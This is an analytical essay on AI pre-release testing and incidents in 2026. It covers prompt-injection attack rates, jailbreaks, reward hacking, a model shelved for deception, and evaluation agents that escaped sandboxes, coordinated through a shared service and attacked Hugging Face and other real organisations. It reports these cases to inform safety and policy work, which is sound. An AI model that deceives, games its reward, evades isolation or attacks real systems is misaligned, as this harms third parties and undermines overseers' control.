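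An 11.2% attack success rate is too high for an agent that reads strangers' web pages, so Anthropic had good reason to keep the preview small. In November 2025 it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model with better safeguards, against an automated attacker that adapted its attempts. The two tests differed, so the fall does not measure the improvement exactly. Anthropic also designed and scored both, and the earlier failure of twelve published defences is a reason to wait for outsiders to repeat the tests. But subscribers could read the first figures before deciding whether to connect the agent to their email.

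A test can also stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised limits and the other of how it reported its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

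Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as publicity, but he doubted that this was the whole explanation, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, some users were threatening to switch to Anthropic, and OpenAI had a conference for developers the next day. OpenAI was also under investigation by California's attorney general. These unusual reasons for caution make its decision weak evidence of what it would do in a calmer year. The comparison was also not very demanding, because the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out attacks of its own in simulation, which the UK institute described that same day.

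Developers catch some problems earlier, while they are still training a model. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described this work at the end of August, but other companies that train models in similar ways could have used the warning in spring.

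### Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic withdrew the model because it could not comply quickly without disabling it for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

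Fable 5 was tested extensively, although the order makes it look like a failure of testing. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic had its own teams, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, which here meant a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The company wrote at launch that narrower jailbreaks existed for every safeguard in the industry, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

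The reported jailbreak was narrow. By Anthropic's account, it consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws. In a demonstration, it uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic was defending its product and had received only verbal evidence from the government, so its description may not cover everything the officials had seen. The testers had looked for universal jailbreaks and established that none was easy to find. If Anthropic's description is accurate, they did not miss one, and the government acted on a weaker kind.

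The dispute was therefore about what result is good enough for release, and more testing would not have settled it. Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. A government that had helped with the testing could have stated its standard beforehand. Instead, customers lost access to the model until Anthropic restored it on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

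More testing would still have found more jailbreaks, because no test team can spend as much time on it as the public. Anthropic said Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users. If one in 100,000 of 200 million users spent an hour trying to get past the safeguards, they would spend 2,000 hours in total, roughly what the invited testers spent over weeks.

### A warning too small to notice

Testing before release missed a more serious problem in Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful Anthropic model. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of how badly the model could behave. It had since found out because Mythos 5 attacked real organisations during a test.

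Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. The training for the first included some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and on these Anthropic rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the second version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It also penalised the second version for asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

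After the attacks, Anthropic built a hacking exercise that resembled the test in which they had happened and could not be solved within its permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The program that ran the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates do not predict behaviour in ordinary use, but the gap between the models is large. Before release, nobody had thought to combine an impossible task with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

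### When the test does the damage

Developers test how dangerous a model could be by switching off some of the safeguards that customers get and asking it to break into practice systems. This is safe only while the practice systems are sealed off from the internet.

OpenAI's test environments were not sealed well enough. In July 2026 it was testing several models, mainly one that it had built for internal research, on a very difficult set of hacking tasks. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to use a shared internal service as a message board, got onto the internet through flaws in that service, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*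 (2026).

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

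OpenAI had not run its usual monitoring on these tests. It later estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. When it repeated the tasks with the instructions and software used with the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

The news led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents that Anthropic found in 141,006 test runs, and the company later found a fourth. An outside partner had built all four exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

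- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and took data from it.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- A research model broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised that the system was real.
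- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The UK government's institute had trouble in its own hacking tests too. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In the case Anthropic later discussed, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

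### Who knew, and when

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Publication by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 21 July; full report 26 August |
| First three Anthropic incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January 2026 | August | September |

Both companies published quickly once they understood what had happened. On 27 July, three days after finding the incidents, Anthropic told the affected organisations it could reach. Most of the delay came before discovery. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents went undiscovered for about three months, and the fourth for about seven. A shorter embargo would not have reduced that delay, because nobody had reported a failure. The two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing and might never have known without the search.

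OpenAI's discovery date makes it look somewhat better than it should. In late May, one of its teams had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The service the agents misused broke down on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it, but the people in charge did not understand what the agents had been doing. The tests resumed, and the agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off.

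Publishing within a week also meant publishing an interpretation that Anthropic later revised. On 30 July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently thought they were in a simulation. It also found it cautiously encouraging that its newest model, a research model, had stopped by itself. By September it had rerun the models from various points in the records and changed its mind. Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that its targets were real, and it continued even when researchers made that evidence clearer. The research model carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop looked like luck.

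Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. The early notice was still right for the victims, because they needed to change their passwords and could not wait six weeks for an explanation of the model's reasoning. A company can publish the facts first and explain them after it has done the experiments.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about how closely it watched them. The state is seeking court-ordered changes in how OpenAI works, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation,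 and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

No court has tested these claims yet, and the public record supports parts of both sides' arguments. OpenAI admits that early signs should have prompted a faster response, which helps the state. But OpenAI had checked the isolation of its test systems, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown vulnerabilities. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI discovered that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned this from Hugging Face. In its August report, OpenAI says that it learned from its own alert and then notified Hugging Face.

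The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. If so, outsiders judging the risk of such tests had seen about a third of the cases. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, adds that some of the incidents allegedly involved access to personal data.

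An OpenAI spokesperson responded to California's lawsuit by saying that the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI developer had identified, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Such reports, like any written record of a model's risks, can help a prosecutor. But not publishing can also create legal risk, since one of the lawsuit's main complaints is about incidents that OpenAI did not publish.

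### Should outside testing be compulsory?

Jackson thought OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should make such a decision alone. The best model on the market earns the most money, and a cautious company can lose customers to a careless one. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. In earlier cases, Swiss officials and NIST found it easier to reject a design because they had not built it, which supports part of his argument. Companies also differ in how much outside scrutiny they accept. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI's successor a D−.

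A legal requirement for outside red-teaming would delay releases. The delay would hurt people who would use a better model to find and repair vulnerabilities, and OpenAI expects rival models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Supporters can reply that developers already accept such delays. According to Seetharaman, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. A limited preview can also let defenders start work while the tests continue. The case for a requirement is stronger if the law also sets a deadline for the testers, because a slow or understaffed institute could otherwise hold up a model indefinitely, much as developers once held up publication by never issuing a patch.

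Each additional tester is also another person who could leak a model's secrets or misuse a version without safeguards. A developer can limit this risk by keeping the model on its own servers, or by having testers work in its offices, as METR's investigators did for six days at OpenAI. But restricting access limits what outsiders can find. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Giving testers all of this access would put the secrets at some risk under any arrangement.

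The cost would be hardest for small companies to bear. For one investigation, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The company behind Tally, the invented payment agent, could not afford anything similar. A law could exempt it by covering only the most powerful models, or a public institute could do the testing for free. An exemption would protect competition, but it would also exempt some dangerous products, because Tally can empty a bank account using a model of ordinary ability. A short, standard test of what an agent does with text from strangers would be cheaper than a full investigation and more relevant to Tally's customers.

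Some critics of compulsory testing worry more about false reassurance. A company could advertise that its product had passed, and buyers might stop asking questions. Fable 5 had been through thousands of hours of attacks, and Mythos 5 had been through Anthropic's full audit. Testers can reduce the problem by publishing what they tried, how long they spent, what access they had and what they left out. Few buyers will read this, although insurers and large customters might. Advertising also reassures buyers about products that nobody outside the company has tested, so the reassurance from compulsory testing should be compared with that.

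Outside investigators can also be less independent than they look. OpenAI chose the period that METR could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also admitted that some of its editorial decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Investigators would have less reason to make such decisions if the law guaranteed them access.

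The hardest objection to answer is that tests differ from real use. Developers test models without safeguards that the released version will have, which makes a model look worse. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In its simulated exercises, Anthropic found that its newer models did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Robert Kirk of the UK institute still considered GPT-6 Astra's attacks worrying, because the model was unsure whether it was in a simulation and attacked even targets that it had described as real.

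Testers can make an exercise more realistic, but realism also made the 2026 tests dangerous. A live internet connection lets testers see what a model does to real systems, but it also lets the model harm them. Anthropic now requires outside partners that test its unreleased models for hacking to keep them off the internet by default, check the isolation before each evaluation, confirm that every task has a solution, and watch the runs as they happen. These rules should prevent another open connection, but they also remove some of the conditions under which the models behaved worst, such as impossible tasks. Testers therefore need to recreate those conditions separately inside a sealed system. A limited preview with the normal safeguards in place can then provide some evidence from real use, while remaining small enough that the developer can still phone everyone affected.

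Even a law that addressed all these objections would do little to inform customers or competitors unless it also specified what testers may publish and by when. If the report on GPT-6 Astra had been due on launch day, the model's first customers would have had it 25 days sooner.
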